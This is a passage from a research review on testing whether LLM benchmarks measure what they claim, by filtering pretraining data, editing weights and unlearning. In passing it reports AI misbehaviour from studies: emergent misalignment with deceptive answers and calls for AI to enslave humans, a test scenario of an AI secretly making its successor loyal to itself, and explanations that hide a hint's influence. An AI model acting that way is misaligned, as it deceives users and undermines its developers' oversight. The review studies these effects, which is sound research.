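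The strong filter removed about half of the unfiltered model's margin over guessing, both on the 405 questions with shortcuts and on the other 868. The weak filter removed a third on the questions with shortcuts and half on the others. Picking the right option without seeing the question may itself take some knowledge of biology. Dropping the questions with shortcuts makes the test harder to game, but it also discards questions whose scores depend on that knowledge.

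The filtered model may still have some of the target knowledge, either from documents the blocklist missed or by inference from ordinary biology. Its cloze score was at the guessing rate, which suggests that it does not have much. But the cloze version is hard, and even the unfiltered model scored only 11 points above guessing, so a little knowledge might help a model recognize an answer without raising its cloze score.

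Two other results suggest that the answer options themselves help models score well. O'Brien and colleagues searched for activation changes that would make the filtered models answer correctly, and the changes they found raised multiple-choice scores but not cloze scores. They also trained filtered models on hazardous papers that Claude had rewritten with false information. They expected scores to fall, but scores often rose. They suspect that the biological vocabulary helped the models exploit patterns in the questions.

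Models pretrained without the relevant material could also show which individual questions don't depend on that knowledge. One correct answer from one model is weak evidence, because a guess is right a quarter of the time. If five such models guessed independently, all five would be right on a given question with probability 0.25⁵, or about 0.001, so they would all get about one of the 1,273 questions right by luck. Similar models will agree more often than that because they share biases, such as favoring long answers. But a question that can be answered through such a bias doesn't require the knowledge either. After dropping these questions, researchers would need new models to test the shorter benchmark, because the score gap between the original models and models trained on the material would come partly from how the questions were selected.

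### Filtering single tokens

Removing whole documents discards a lot of harmless text. Rathi and Radford instead trained a classifier to label individual tokens and removed only those about medicine, which they used as a stand-in for a dangerous subject. In the most thorough version, they replaced each medical token with a placeholder that the model was not trained to predict. Their models had between 61 million and 1.8 billion weights.

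The largest token-filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computation. With document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30. The effect grew with model size. On two sets of medical exam questions, the filtered models scored close to chance. Scores on biology fell slightly, as they should for a neighboring subject, and scores on other subjects held steady.

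Filtering became much less effective when Rathi and Radford added a few random errors to the labels, and even the best classifier disagreed with the reference labels on 11% of tokens. Removing more text than necessary can make up for a poor classifier, but the model then learns everything else somewhat less well. The classifier also identifies tokens about medicine, which are not always the tokens that improve a model's medical ability.

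Rathi and Radford trained their filtered and unfiltered chat models to refuse medical questions and answer ordinary ones. The models that had never learned the medical tokens refused new medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable increase on ordinary questions. The researchers think these models only had to separate familiar tokens from unfamiliar ones. A high score on a refusal benchmark may therefore reflect ignorance of a topic rather than judgment about it.

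### Knowledge in removable weights

A newer approach trains one model on all the data but confines the chosen knowledge to weights that researchers can later remove. A single training run then produces models with and without that knowledge, so researchers don't need a second run and chance differences between runs don't affect the comparison.

In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) reserve a small part of the network for the target subject. Text labeled as belonging to that subject updates only the reserved weights. When the model trains on text labeled as other subjects, they switch the reserved weights off so that the model learns to work without them. Unlabeled text can update all the weights, but in practice any material in it about the target subject mostly changes the reserved weights, which have already specialized. After training, they set the reserved weights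 to zero.

This method was used to remove biology from a small model trained on Wikipedia. Bringing the model back to the normal level then took 92 million tokens of biology text, as many as after strict document filtering, compared with 13 million after RMU.

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) adds separate modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. With accurate labels, removing a module had nearly the same effect as filtering the data. When half the text was unlabelled, filtering worked badly. The filtered model predicted text from the forbidden subjects as well as an ordinary model does 85% of the way through training, while the modular model predicted it only as well as an ordinary model does at 60%. These figures are averages of three runs and vary by about a percentage point, but the largest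 models, with two and five billion weights, had one run each.

Roland and colleagues can also raise a module's strength gradually from 0 to 1. As they do, the model's performance on that module's subject rises to the normal level, while its general performance stays the same. Researchers could give the model a virology benchmark at each setting and see whether the score rises too. However, Roland and colleagues measured how well the model predicts text, not how well it answers questions. A model with a module at half strength also may not resemble one that has learned half the virology.

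Both methods require training from scratch. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) tries to avoid this by moving hazardous knowledge into removable parts of a pretrained model.

### Grammar without direct examples

In studies of grammar, researchers remove every example of a construction from the pretraining data and test whether the model still handles it correctly. Patil, Jumelet and colleagues (2024), in *Filtered Corpus Training (FiCT) Shows that Language Models can Generalize*, did this for many of the constructions in BLiMP, a benchmark of nearly identical sentence pairs in which one sentence is grammatical and the other is not. A model passes an item if it assigns the grammatical sentence a higher probability. Removing the examples made little difference to accuracy, according to *Finding Structure in Language Models* (2024), a thesis that includes the work.

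A steady score after filtering would count against WMDP, which is meant to test knowledge that nobody can work out from general reading, such as an obscure laboratory result. It counts in favor of BLiMP, because a speaker who knows the rules of English can judge a construction they have never met. If accuracy had collapsed, BLiMP would have looked like a test of memory for examples. The result shows that the models don't need such memories, though they could still be passing some items by using a simpler pattern than the rule being tested.

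Misra and Mahowald (2024), in *Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena*, studied how language models learn phrases like "a beautiful five days." They trained models on about 100 million words with all such phrases removed. The models still learned this odd construction better than distorted versions of it, so they had not simply become tolerant of strange word orders. Misra and Mahowald also removed other material and found evidence that the models had generalized from related phrases such as "a few days."

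Filtering can also change a corpus in unintended ways. In *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* (2026), removing the sentences that give direct evidence of how English forms questions seems to have helped some models learn the rule. Those sentences were unusually complex, so removing them may have made the corpus easier to learn from.

Patil and colleagues' results are also a reason not to rely on text prediction alone. Transformers, the design behind current language models, predicted text better than LSTMs, an older design, but the two generalized equally well to the missing constructions.

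### Facts a model has read but cannot give

Adding material has shown that including a fact in the pretraining data is not enough to make it accessible to the model. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) trained models from scratch on biographies of invented people, fine-tuned them to answer questions about some of these people, and tested them on the others.

When the training data had one biography per person, the models answered 9.7% of the test questions correctly. When it had five versions of each biography, with the same facts but different wording and sentence order, they answered 96.6% correctly.

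The single biographies did contain enough to learn from. Mixing questions about some people into pretraining raised accuracy on the others above 85%, although each person still had only one biography. The facts were in the data in both cases, so the model's ability to use them to answer questions depended on how it had learned them.

A record of a model's training data is better evidence that the model hasn't learned a fact than that it has. The model can't have learned a fact that was missing from the data and that it can't infer. When it fails a test on a fact that was in the data, the test may be faulty, or the fact may be stored in a form the model can't retrieve.

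### Planted test questions

Researchers can also add a benchmark's own questions to the training data to measure how much memorization alone raises the score. *Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) provides pairs of models for such experiments. In each pair, the standard model was trained on a large English corpus, and the other was trained the same way on that corpus with book passages, biographies and test sets inserted.

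Because the insertions are random, researchers can compare planted questions with unplanted ones inside the same model. Any difference is due to the planting, not to variation between training runs. Wei and colleagues found that models memorize inserted text less when the corpus is larger and when the text appears earlier in training, so a leaked question may have little effect on the final score.

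Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, fine-tuned models on known amounts of test questions. Leaked questions raised accuracy by 0.187 on a scale from 0 to 1, while training on a benchmark's legitimate practice questions gave a reading of −0.012. Among 47 public models, however, the ranking on the original questions correlated at 0.997 with a ranking that used paraphrases to control for contamination. Contamination can make a score a poor measure of a model's ability but barely change the order of the models if it affects them about equally.

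### Text about how AI behaves

O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge but not for dispositions, such as a tendency to write abusive text, because a model can acquire a disposition without reading particular documents. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested a disposition by changing what models read about AI. They trained four models with 6.9 billion weights each, using about 20,000 GPU hours per model. One was trained on ordinary data and one on data with most discussion of AI removed. The other two were trained on ordinary data plus about 1% synthetic documents, which described AI systems behaving badly for one model and well for the other.

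The test has 4,174 questions. Each describes a situation and offers two actions, one of them misaligned, meaning that the AI would act against its developers' wishes. For example, it might secretly make its successor loyal to itself. The researchers had generated synthetic documents about similar situations for the 2,671 questions based on articles, but not for the rest, which are based on textbooks. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action.

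| Training data | Article questions | Textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Stories of misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Stories of aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |

The stories of well-behaved AI lowered the score almost as much on the textbook questions as on the questions that matched the documents, so the model had not just memorized what to do in particular situations. The stories of misaligned AI changed the score only on the questions that matched the documents. However, Claude wrote both sets of questions in the same two-option format, so a model could do well on both by learning which option sounds more responsible. The filter's effect is also hard to interpret, because the filter removed 9.3% of the pretraining documents, including some about science fiction characters.

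After both models had the same further training and were prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on the aligned stories chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. The models were only choosing between described actions, though, and a model may choose differently when carrying out a task.

In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) continued the pretraining of GLM-4.5-Air, a model with about 110 billion weights. The added 190 million tokens were about dispatchers who choose trading ships by a charter of rules instead of by profit. They then fine-tuned the model on 8,192 examples in which the charter and profit led to the same choice. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time.

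Changing just 164 of the examples to favor profit cut this to 13%. Yet in conversation, the two versions of the model were about equally accurate on the charter's clauses and about equally likely to claim to prefer rules to profit. A questionnaire about the model's values would have given both versions nearly the same score, even though the change had reversed the model's choices.

The 164 examples may have changed only how the model picks ships and left a broader tendency to follow rules in place. But the model followed the charter less and less as doing so became more expensive, so the new behavior was not a fixed habit. At least in this task, the model's stated values were a poor measure of what it would do.

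## Damage to capabilities that were not targeted

Filtering dangerous biology out of the pretraining data barely changed how O'Brien and colleagues' models scored on general tests. Changing the weights of a finished model usually affects untargeted capabilities more. A virology score may then fall only because the model has become worse at reading questions, following instructions or giving answers in the required form.

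### Early evidence from editing

In *Model Editing Harms General Abilities of Large Language Models*, Gu, Xu and colleagues (2024) applied four editing methods to three models and retested the models on eight tasks unrelated to the edits. One method, KN, changes neurons that seem to express a fact. A single KN edit altered less than 1% of LLaMA-1 7B's weights and brought its scores on all eight tasks close to zero. ROME, another of the four methods, lowered scores more gradually as edits accumulated.

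Two of the tasks, judging whether a review is positive and whether one sentence follows from another, have only two possible answers. A model that could no longer judge sentiment but still answered would be right about half the time. A score near zero therefore suggests that the model had stopped giving usable answers. If so, its score on any knowledge test would also have collapsed, whether or not the test was valid.

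Gu and colleagues attributed the damage to excessive changes to the weights. In GPT-2 XL, one ROME edit changed 20% of the weights in the edited matrix by more than 7.7%, and 15 edits changed 72.8% of them by that much. Their remedy, RECT, keeps only the 40% of each update with the largest relative changes. It preserved over 94% of the editing performance and protected question answering and summarization, but not sentiment analysis. RECT failed in a harder test in *ManiEdit* (2026), which edited Qwen2.5-7B with free text instead of short facts. After 100 edits with RECT, accuracy on three language tasks was close to zero.

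Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last*, explain why long runs of edits can end so abruptly. In a simplified version of ROME's update, the squared size of the edited matrix W after n edits is

‖Wₙ‖² = ‖Wₙ₋₁‖² + (‖v_new‖² − ‖v_old‖²) / ‖k‖²

where k is the subject's key, v_old is the value the matrix gave before the edit, and v_new is the value the editor wants. The new values tend to be larger than the old ones, so each edit enlarges the matrix. A larger matrix leads the editor to choose still larger values, and the growth becomes roughly exponential.

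### What newer editing methods still lose

The remedy in *Norm Anchors* is to shrink each new value to the typical size in the unedited model. After 20,877 CounterFact edits with this method, Llama-3-8B still gave the new object a higher probability than the original in 98.0% of cases, compared with 51.0%, about chance, for ordinary MEMIT. But specificity, the score on similar facts about other subjects, fell from 89.8% before editing to 60.4%.

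Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, found that MEMIT and AlphaEdit both failed after about 2,000 edits to Llama-3-8B made one at a time, but the model still worked after 10,000 edits made together. They derived an update that, for a single layer, gives the same weights after each edit as editing all the facts so far at once. Their upper bound on the growth of the weights rises in proportion to the number of edits for methods that ignore earlier edits, rises with the logarithm of that number for methods that protect earlier edits, and stays constant for the new update.

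With this update, Qwen3-8B scored 72.5% on MMLU after 1,000 edits and 70.5% after 10,000. The scores move in steps of half a point, which suggests a sample of about 200 questions and a decline of about four. Locality, which measures whether the model keeps its original answers to unrelated prompts, was only 11.3% after 1,000 CounterFact edits and 8.8% after 10,000. A steady MMLU score evidently doesn't guarantee that edits leave nearby facts unchanged. In Huang and colleagues' tests, even single edits to GPT-J changed nearly 65% of the facts that should have stayed the same.

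Other methods also cause small average losses that hide larger losses on individual tasks. *EngramEdit* (2026), which edits stored entries for short word sequences, kept over 96% of a model's average score on six general tasks after 5,000 edits, but the score for recognizing paraphrases fell further. Suresh and Hariharan found that long runs of AlphaEdit edits lowered scores on reading comprehension and commonsense tests and also harmed the model's refusal behavior. Scores on a benchmark of harmful requests could therefore change after thousands of edits to unrelated facts, such as facts about sports and cities.

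*CRANE* found that fine-tuning models that reason before answering deeply enough for a new fact to generalize also destroyed the format of their reasoning. A scoring program that expects that format may then mark the model as not knowing a fact that it does know.

*Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad* (Anand, 2026) found damage that the usual controls miss. Anand made 1,000 edits to Qwen2.5-7B, then asked about other facts while showing the model passages that agreed or disagreed with its stored knowledge. The margin between the probabilities of the remembered answer and the passage's answer measures how strongly the model favors one answer over the other. In an undamaged model, decisions with wide margins are more often right. Anand ranked the decisions by margin, calculated the error rate as each decision was added, and averaged those rates.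 The last column shows how much this average rose after the edits.

| Alteration | MMLU | Perplexity (lower is better) | Rise in average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.8% | 9.8 | 0 |
| Random noise, same size as the mild LoRA edits | 62.5% | 9.9 | 0.005 |
| Mild LoRA edits | 62.8% | 29.0 | 0.107 |
| MEMIT edits | 60.5% | 11.5 | 0.102 |
| Strongest random noise | 37.3% | 26.0 | 0.088 |

LoRA, which fine-tunes a model by training a small set of added weights, left the model's MMLU score unchanged but harmed its judgment of evidence more than noise strong enough to ruin that score. When Anand supplied documents from a search, some of them misleading, accuracy fell from 59.2% to 47.1% after the LoRA edits and to 45.4% after the MEMIT edits. A researcher could easily mistake such a fall for lost knowledge on a benchmark that supplies documents.

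Anand also tested five combinations of model and editing method at 1,000 edits. Three fell to about the guessing rate on MMLU, although their edit success stayed at 100% and their locality looked normal. One of the three was AlphaEdit on Qwen2.5-7B. That result may depend on the set-up, since AlphaEdit kept an efficacy of 84.6% on a Qwen2.5 model after more than 20,000 edits in the *Norm Anchors* experiments. But efficacy would not have revealed a collapse in either case.

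### How far unlearning spreads

Rinberg, Shilov and colleagues (2025), in *RippleBench*, measured how the damage from unlearning changes with distance from the target. They extracted 584 topics from WMDP's biosecurity questions and ranked the 1,000 most similar Wikipedia articles for each. Claude then wrote questions from the articles, 352,961 in all. For topics at distance x, the ripple effect is

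R(x) = average of (accuracy before unlearning − accuracy after it)

The topics nearest to influenza B include other flu viruses. Those around rank 200 are still about virology, and those beyond rank 500 include lists of films.

All eight unlearning methods lowered Llama-3-8B's accuracy most on topics close to the target. TAR and GradDiff left accuracy well below the original at every distance from the target, while circuit breaking left it near the original on remote topics. Earlier reports had found that these same methods caused little general loss on MMLU. RMU's curve of accuracy by distance was nearly the same in every model family tested, as was the curve for ELM, which trains a model to imitate one that doesn't know the subject. How far the damage spreads therefore seems to depend more on the method than on the model.

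After unlearning, accuracy fell much further on the WMDP questions than on questions about the closest Wikipedia topics. Rinberg and colleagues conclude that unlearning suppresses particular wordings more than the underlying concepts. If they are right, a low WMDP score may not mean that a model lacks knowledge of the subject. But the Wikipedia questions are probably less specialized than WMDP's, so the smaller drop may mean that unlearning left easier knowledge intact, as it should.

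Another complication is that the correct answer is C in 44.1% of the generated questions and A in only 10.2%. Rinberg and colleagues argue that this does not matter because both models answer the same questions. It could matter if unlearning changes which letter a model defaults to, since a model that always chose C would score 44% without any knowledge of the subject.

*Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning* (Tang and Khanna, 2026) compares unlearning with SimNPO alone to unlearning with SimNPO plus a new term, which pushes the activations for forget-set texts away from those for other texts. Across 13 measures of general ability, adding the term lowered no score by more than 0.037. The largest fall, on a coding test, was a difference of six problems out of 164. The new term therefore did little damage to the measured abilities, but the comparison does not show how much damage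 unlearning itself did, because both models had gone through it.

The comparison with an unaltered model is less favorable. Zephyr-7B started at 44.0% on WMDP's cybersecurity questions and 58.1% on MMLU. The table shows how many points it lost with each method.

| Method | Cybersecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| PDU | 7.4 | 0.9 |
| UNDIAL | 7.5 | 4.3 |
| NPO | 10.9 | 5.0 |
| SimNPO | 15.1 | 5.5 |
| RMU | 15.8 | 1.0 |
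| GradDiff | 17.8 | 9.5 |

The losses can also build up. Over four successive requests to forget news articles, a Llama model trained with SimNPO lost 37% of its score on the news it was meant to keep. With the new term, it lost only 3%, but it also forgot less at each later request.

The new term did make the model's answers repetitive, but only on forget-set questions, so the 13 measures could not detect it. The most frequent four-token sequence rose from 5.6% to 47.4% of the text. Tang and Khanna point out that their forgetting score gives a model credit for not reproducing the answer, whether the model no longer knows it or is producing gibberish.

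### Narrow fine-tuning with broad effects

Fine-tuning can change a model's behavior on subjects absent from the training examples. Betley and colleagues (2025) trained models to write insecure code, and the models then gave harmful or deceptive answers to questions unrelated to code. Some advocated that AI enslave humans. Kassem, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving Your MNEME*, reproduced this effect, called emergent misalignment, in a seven-billion-parameter Qwen coding model. It gave harmful or toxic answers to about 4.7% of the evaluation prompts, roughly the same rate as a model more than four times as large.

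Kassem and colleagues attribute such effects to overlap in how models store information. On this account, emergent misalignment is accidental damage. Alternatively, insecure code and malicious advice may both express one general disposition to do harm, and the training may have strengthened it. A theory of that disposition would then predict the broad change.

If one disposition underlies both insecure code and harmful answers, a rise in harmful answers after training on insecure code is convergent evidence for a test of harmful behavior. If the rise is accidental, it is only weak evidence of what the test measures. An equal amount of training on secure code would be a useful control, because the text is similar but harmless. Other side effects would help to distinguish the two explanations. Kassem and colleagues' model also got worse in some academic subjects, which a harmful disposition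 would not explain, so at least part of the change was probably accidental.

A refusal benchmark might miss the change altogether, because these models differ from jailbroken ones and score lower on standard jailbreak benchmarks, according to Kassem and colleagues. The effects of narrow training also do not always spread. In Baines and colleagues' experiment, training on 164 trading examples reversed a model's choices but hardly affected its stated values.

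### Damage and expected overlap

Some losses outside the target are appropriate. For example, a model that has unlearned virology should do worse on biology questions that require it. If its biology score doesn't change at all, that is a reason to doubt either the unlearning or the biology exam. Rinberg and colleagues similarly distinguish unavoidable ripple effects, which occur because a model could otherwise rebuild the removed knowledge from related facts, from incidental ones, which occur because two topics often appear together in text.

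Distance from the target alone cannot show whether a loss comes from overlapping knowledge or from damage to unrelated knowledge. Similarity between Wikipedia articles reflects shared vocabulary as well as shared knowledge, so the closest article to the one on the herbicide Agent Orange is about an album of that name. But most topics beyond rank 500 are unrelated to the target, and overlap can explain almost none of the loss on those topics.

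PDU and UNDIAL lowered Zephyr's cybersecurity score by almost the same amount, but UNDIAL lowered its MMLU score by over four times as many points. SimNPO likewise lowered MMLU more than RMU did for a similar drop in the cybersecurity score. If the MMLU losses came from questions that require knowledge of cybersecurity, similar losses on the target should have brought similar losses on MMLU. Most of the MMLU loss under UNDIAL and SimNPO therefore looks like damage to capabilities that were not targeted. This assumes that equal cybersecurity scores mean equal forgetting, which is doubtful for RMU in particular, because retraining recovers so much of what it suppresses.

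### Subtracting a matched control

Researchers can estimate the damage by making a control alteration of the same kind and size with a different target. In an invented example, a team makes one copy of a model unlearn virology and gives another copy the same treatment with texts about Roman history. The table shows how many points each copy loses.

| | Virology (target) | Biology (neighboring) | Law (unrelated) |
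|---|---|---|---|
| Unlearning virology | 30 | 12 | 2 |
| Control alteration | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Remainder | 26 | 8 | 0 |

Based on the control, about 4 of the 30 points lost on virology seem to come from the procedure itself. The estimate from the law score alone would have been only 2 points, perhaps because slightly worse reading lowers science scores more than law scores.

The team has to explain the remaining 8 points lost on biology. Suppose experts judged that 30% of the biology questions require virology. If the model lost 26 points on those questions and nothing on the rest, its biology score would fall by 0.3 × 26, or 7.8 points, which is close to 8. If the experts said 10%, overlap would explain only 2.6 points, and the unlearning must have removed other biology too. The experts have to make this estimate before the experiment, because almost any remainder can look reasonable once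 the results are known.

Subtracting a control's effect works only if the control causes the same incidental damage as the real intervention. Random noise of equal size usually does too little damage. In Anand's experiment it lowered MMLU by a quarter of a point, so subtracting its effect would have corrected for almost nothing. Anand therefore also increased the noise in five steps, which allowed a comparison between MEMIT and noise that lowered MMLU slightly more than MEMIT did. MEMIT still reduced the spread of the margins much more than that noise did.

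Anand's other control used the real editing procedure but trained each fact toward another fact's answer. After 100 edits with an aggressive form of LoRA, the control reduced the spread about as much as the proper edits did, so Anand attributed that effect to fine-tuning in general. The control was no longer useful at 1,000 edits, because inserting that many mismatched facts with a MEMIT-style update destroyed the model.

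Even a good control misses damage tied to the target's subject. If unlearning virology teaches a model to refuse questions about viruses, or to answer them with gibberish, the copy that unlearned Roman history will respond that way only to questions about Rome. The 26 points still include all of that effect, so the team would still need to try other question formats or attempt to recover the knowledge.

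Varying the dose is a further check. If overlap explains the biology loss in the invented example, the two remainders should shrink together at a lower dose, to perhaps 13 and 4 points. If they were 13 and 0, the biology loss would probably be damage that appears only at higher doses. Real damage often has such a threshold. Suresh and Hariharan found AlphaEdit stable up to 3,000 edits but not beyond about 5,000. The best dose for testing a benchmark is therefore one that clearly lowers the target score without changing unrelated scores.

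More training does not always lower accuracy further. Across eight checkpoints in Rinberg and colleagues' study, accuracy fell steadily with RMU, but with ELM it dropped early and then partly recovered. Chance also affects the results. When Anand made the same 1,000 LoRA edits to a Mistral model in three different orders, average error rose by between 0.047 and 0.149.

### Predicting side effects from internal changes

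Because a list of controls can miss unexpected damage, Kassem and colleagues' method, MNEME, starts by looking for changes inside the model. It runs the original and altered models on the same 200 million or so tokens of ordinary text and trains a small network to represent their activations with a shared set of features. It then measures how strongly each feature contributes to each model. Another language model describes the features whose contribution grew or shrank and assigns each to a subject.

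The researchers used RMU to make three models unlearn WMDP's material, then compared the subjects MNEME predicted would be affected with the MMLU subjects whose scores had fallen. The predictions were right 92% to 98% of the time, compared with 47% for random guesses. Retraining on text that strongly activated the affected features partly reversed the side effects, which is some evidence that the features helped cause them.

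The results for emergent misalignment are weaker and harder to interpret. The paper reports an accuracy of 50% in one place and 68.2% in another. The 68.2% accuracy comes with 100% precision and 68.2% recall. This is possible only if every category in the test was actually affected, so a method that always predicted harm would have been 100% accurate.

Such predictions are most useful for testing a benchmark when they are made before anyone looks at the scores. If the features for organic chemistry have shrunk after virology unlearning, the team can add a chemistry exam to its controls and predict how far the score will fall. The exam is still necessary because a feature may change without affecting any answer.

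## Whether moved scores show that an attribute exists

Suppose unlearning lowers a model's virology score, the control scores hold steady, and retraining on other facts does not bring the knowledge back. Even then, on the realist definition, the benchmark is valid only if virology knowledge is also a real attribute of the model. Unlearning might instead have changed several separate things that people group under one name. This possibility is more serious for "reasoning" or "honesty" than for knowledge of a single fact.

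### Freiesleben's objection

Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, argues that realism is too demanding for language models. It is unclear what it would mean for a model to have reasoning as an internal attribute, rather than to give answers like those of a person who reasons. A realist could cite interpretability research, which looks for the mechanisms behind a model's behavior. Freiesleben replies that this research has mainly found mechanisms for narrow behaviors, such as those involving Paris, the Golden Gate Bridge or addition, and not for reasoning.

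A realist could also say that a capability is the behavior itself, but behaviors generally don't cause one another. For example, a model's answers to reasoning questions may correlate with its answers to questions about what other people believe without causing them. Freiesleben argues that without causes, realism describes only which behaviors correlate, much as a nomological network does. Freiesleben would still ascribe capabilities to models, because doing so helps people describe and predict what models do.

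The objection is weaker for benchmarks of factual knowledge, because researchers have found mechanisms for narrow things such as facts. A realist also needs only a common cause behind two behaviors, not for one to cause the other. Freiesleben is right that nobody has shown that reasoning is such a cause, but it may still be one.

### Concepts that split

Eronen (2024), in *Causal complexity and psychological measurement*, starts from a weaker condition than Borsboom's: a measure of something is valid only if that thing causes the result. Even this condition is hard to meet when a concept is vague. Patients who report "impaired concentration" may mean that their mind goes blank, that intrusive thoughts interrupt them, or that they drift off topic. These problems may affect different items on a questionnaire. If so, Eronen argues, no single thing called impaired concentration causes the answers,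 so the questionnaire doesn't measure it.

A refusal benchmark could have the same problem, since steering experiments suggest that a model's judgment of harm and its tendency to refuse can change separately. But a realist does not have to go as far as Eronen. Borsboom allows a test to be valid for several attributes at once, so the questionnaire might measure all three phenomena, though it would be a mistake to treat its total score as the amount of a single attribute.

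Psychologists often use factor analysis, which infers hidden variables from correlations between scores, to decide how many attributes a test measures. Eronen objects that different causal structures can fit the same correlations equally well. For instance, people who do well on one intelligence test tend to do well on others, perhaps because of one general ability, or because many abilities strengthen one another during development. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) found that the "capabilities" such analyses extract from language models' scores are often proxies for model size. Experiments can provide stronger evidence than correlations if researchers know what they are changing.

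### Ill-defined interventions

Total cholesterol is mainly the sum of LDL, which promotes heart disease, and HDL, which protects against it. The philosopher Zili Dong, in *Well-Defined Interventions and Causal Variable Choice*, uses this example to show how an intervention can be ambiguous. A treatment could lower the total by lowering either component, with opposite effects on the heart. "The effect of total cholesterol on heart disease" therefore has no definite size, even in a perfect experiment.

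Virology knowledge may be similar. One team could remove facts about viral structure and another could remove laboratory methods. Both would reduce the model's virology knowledge, but a test of laboratory troubleshooting might register only the second change. In such cases, Dong recommends replacing the total with its components unless the ambiguity is small enough to tolerate.

Miguel Hernán and Sarah Taubman raised a related problem about obesity. People can lose the same amount of weight through exercise or diet, but the two may affect mortality differently. Hernán and Taubman concluded that interventions on obesity are not well defined and that researchers who want to inform policy may do better to study behaviors such as exercise. Dong replies that the difference may come from side effects, since exercise can also lower mortality without changing weight. The interventions would then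 be fat-handed, but obesity itself could still have a definite effect, which researchers might recover by subtracting estimates of the side effects.

This reply also applies to unlearning. If two methods remove the same knowledge but lower a score by different amounts, the cause may be side effects rather than an ill-defined attribute. The size of those side effects depends partly on the model. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) kept the data and the unlearning methods fixed and varied only the model. For the same amount of forgetting, models with more separate representations kept more of what they were meant to keep.

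Interventions on activations can be ambiguous too, because a direction that researchers label "truthfulness" may change several things. *What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) shows that such a label can easily mislead. It tested whether a model's explanation of its answer draws on what caused the answer. Each prompt said that an expert had chosen a particular wrong option. In three models, this raised the rate of choosing that option by 64 to 68 percentage points, but the explanations rarely mentioned the hint.

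In one model, Eftekharizadeh found a direction from which the hint could be read very accurately. Changing the activations along it affected the start of the explanation more than changing them along a comparable random direction did. But a direction fitted in the same way to scrambled labels, which no longer matched the hints, produced 61% to 76% of the effect. Most of the effect therefore had little to do with which option the hint named. Compared only with the random direction, it would have looked like evidence that the explanation used the hint. Eftekharizadeh concludes only that the explanation's use of the hint is "not established," since the model might use it by some other route.

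### Where an edit works

Researchers sometimes edit part of a model, see the behavior change, and conclude that the attribute is located there and is therefore real. Two studies undermine the inference that an attribute is located where editing changes the behavior.

ROME's developers chose which layer to edit by tracing where restoring activations brought back a fact. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* compared the tracing results with edit success for 652 facts that GPT-J knew. If edits work best where a fact is stored, they should succeed more often at layers with strong tracing effects. At layer 6, ROME's usual choice, the correlation was −0.13, and at most other layers it was near zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to only 94.8%.

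These figures partly reflect how easily ROME succeeds. Its average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to predict. But the researchers also tried other editing methods and other tasks, such as erasing a fact, and tracing never explained more than an additional 3.2% of the variation. They suggest that an edit at one layer can override information the model has gathered at other layers.

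Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, returned to the steering experiments on TruthfulQA, using Alpaca-7B, which has 1,024 attention heads. With the original steering method, editing the 16 heads whose activations best distinguished true answers from false ones worked much better than editing 16 random heads, which seemed to show that the chosen heads were special. Wang and Veitch then searched for the best edit at each set of heads by training it to favor the true answers. With these optimized edits, random heads often did as well as the chosen ones, and both did about as well as an edit that could use every head.

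They also tried 24 random heads one at a time. Five worked as well as training across the whole model, and none of the five was good at distinguishing true answers from false ones. The chosen heads did slightly better on multiple-choice scores, so they may have some special role in how the model ranks given answers.

These results count against inferring where an attribute is from where an edit works. They don't show that the attribute doesn't exist, just as a room still has a temperature even if opening any of several windows would cool it. But they do weaken moved scores as evidence that the attribute exists. Wang and Veitch's search rewarded any change that favored the listed true answers, so its success at a random head may be only weak evidence about truthfulness.

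Location can still matter for removing knowledge. In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) trained two models to store personal details of invented people, such as phone numbers, in known weights. They divided the people into six groups and assigned each group a random 5% of the weights across most of the network. Current unlearning methods lowered the models' scores but targeted the right weights poorly, and attacks could bring the details back. A simple method given the correct weights erased the details well and resisted those attacks.

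The experiment also helps realists answer the demand that they locate an attribute. The details affected the models' answers even though the weights that stored them were scattered at random, so an attribute can have effects without being in one place. However, Boglioni and colleagues chose which weights would store the details, so the result doesn't show how ordinary training stores knowledge, let alone a capability such as reasoning.

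### The constant-ratio test

A realist can also test whether several scores depend on one attribute. The simplest model of this kind has one factor:

Xᵢ = λᵢη + εᵢ

Xᵢ is the score on test i, measured from its average, η is the attribute, and εᵢ is error. The loading λᵢ is how far the score moves when the attribute changes by one unit. If an intervention changes the attribute by an average of d and affects the scores in no other way, the errors stay the same on average and

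average change in Xᵢ = λᵢd

Dividing the change in each score by its loading should therefore give d. A different intervention may have a different d, but it must move the scores in the same ratio.

In an invented example, three virology tests have loadings of 1.0, 0.6 and 0.2. If the scores have a single cause and unlearning lowers the first by 20 points, it should lower the others by 12 and 4. Falls of 20, 1 and 0 would give values for d of 20, 1.7 and 0, which counts against a single cause. Either the tests measure different things, or the unlearning affected the first test directly, for example by disrupting its answer format.

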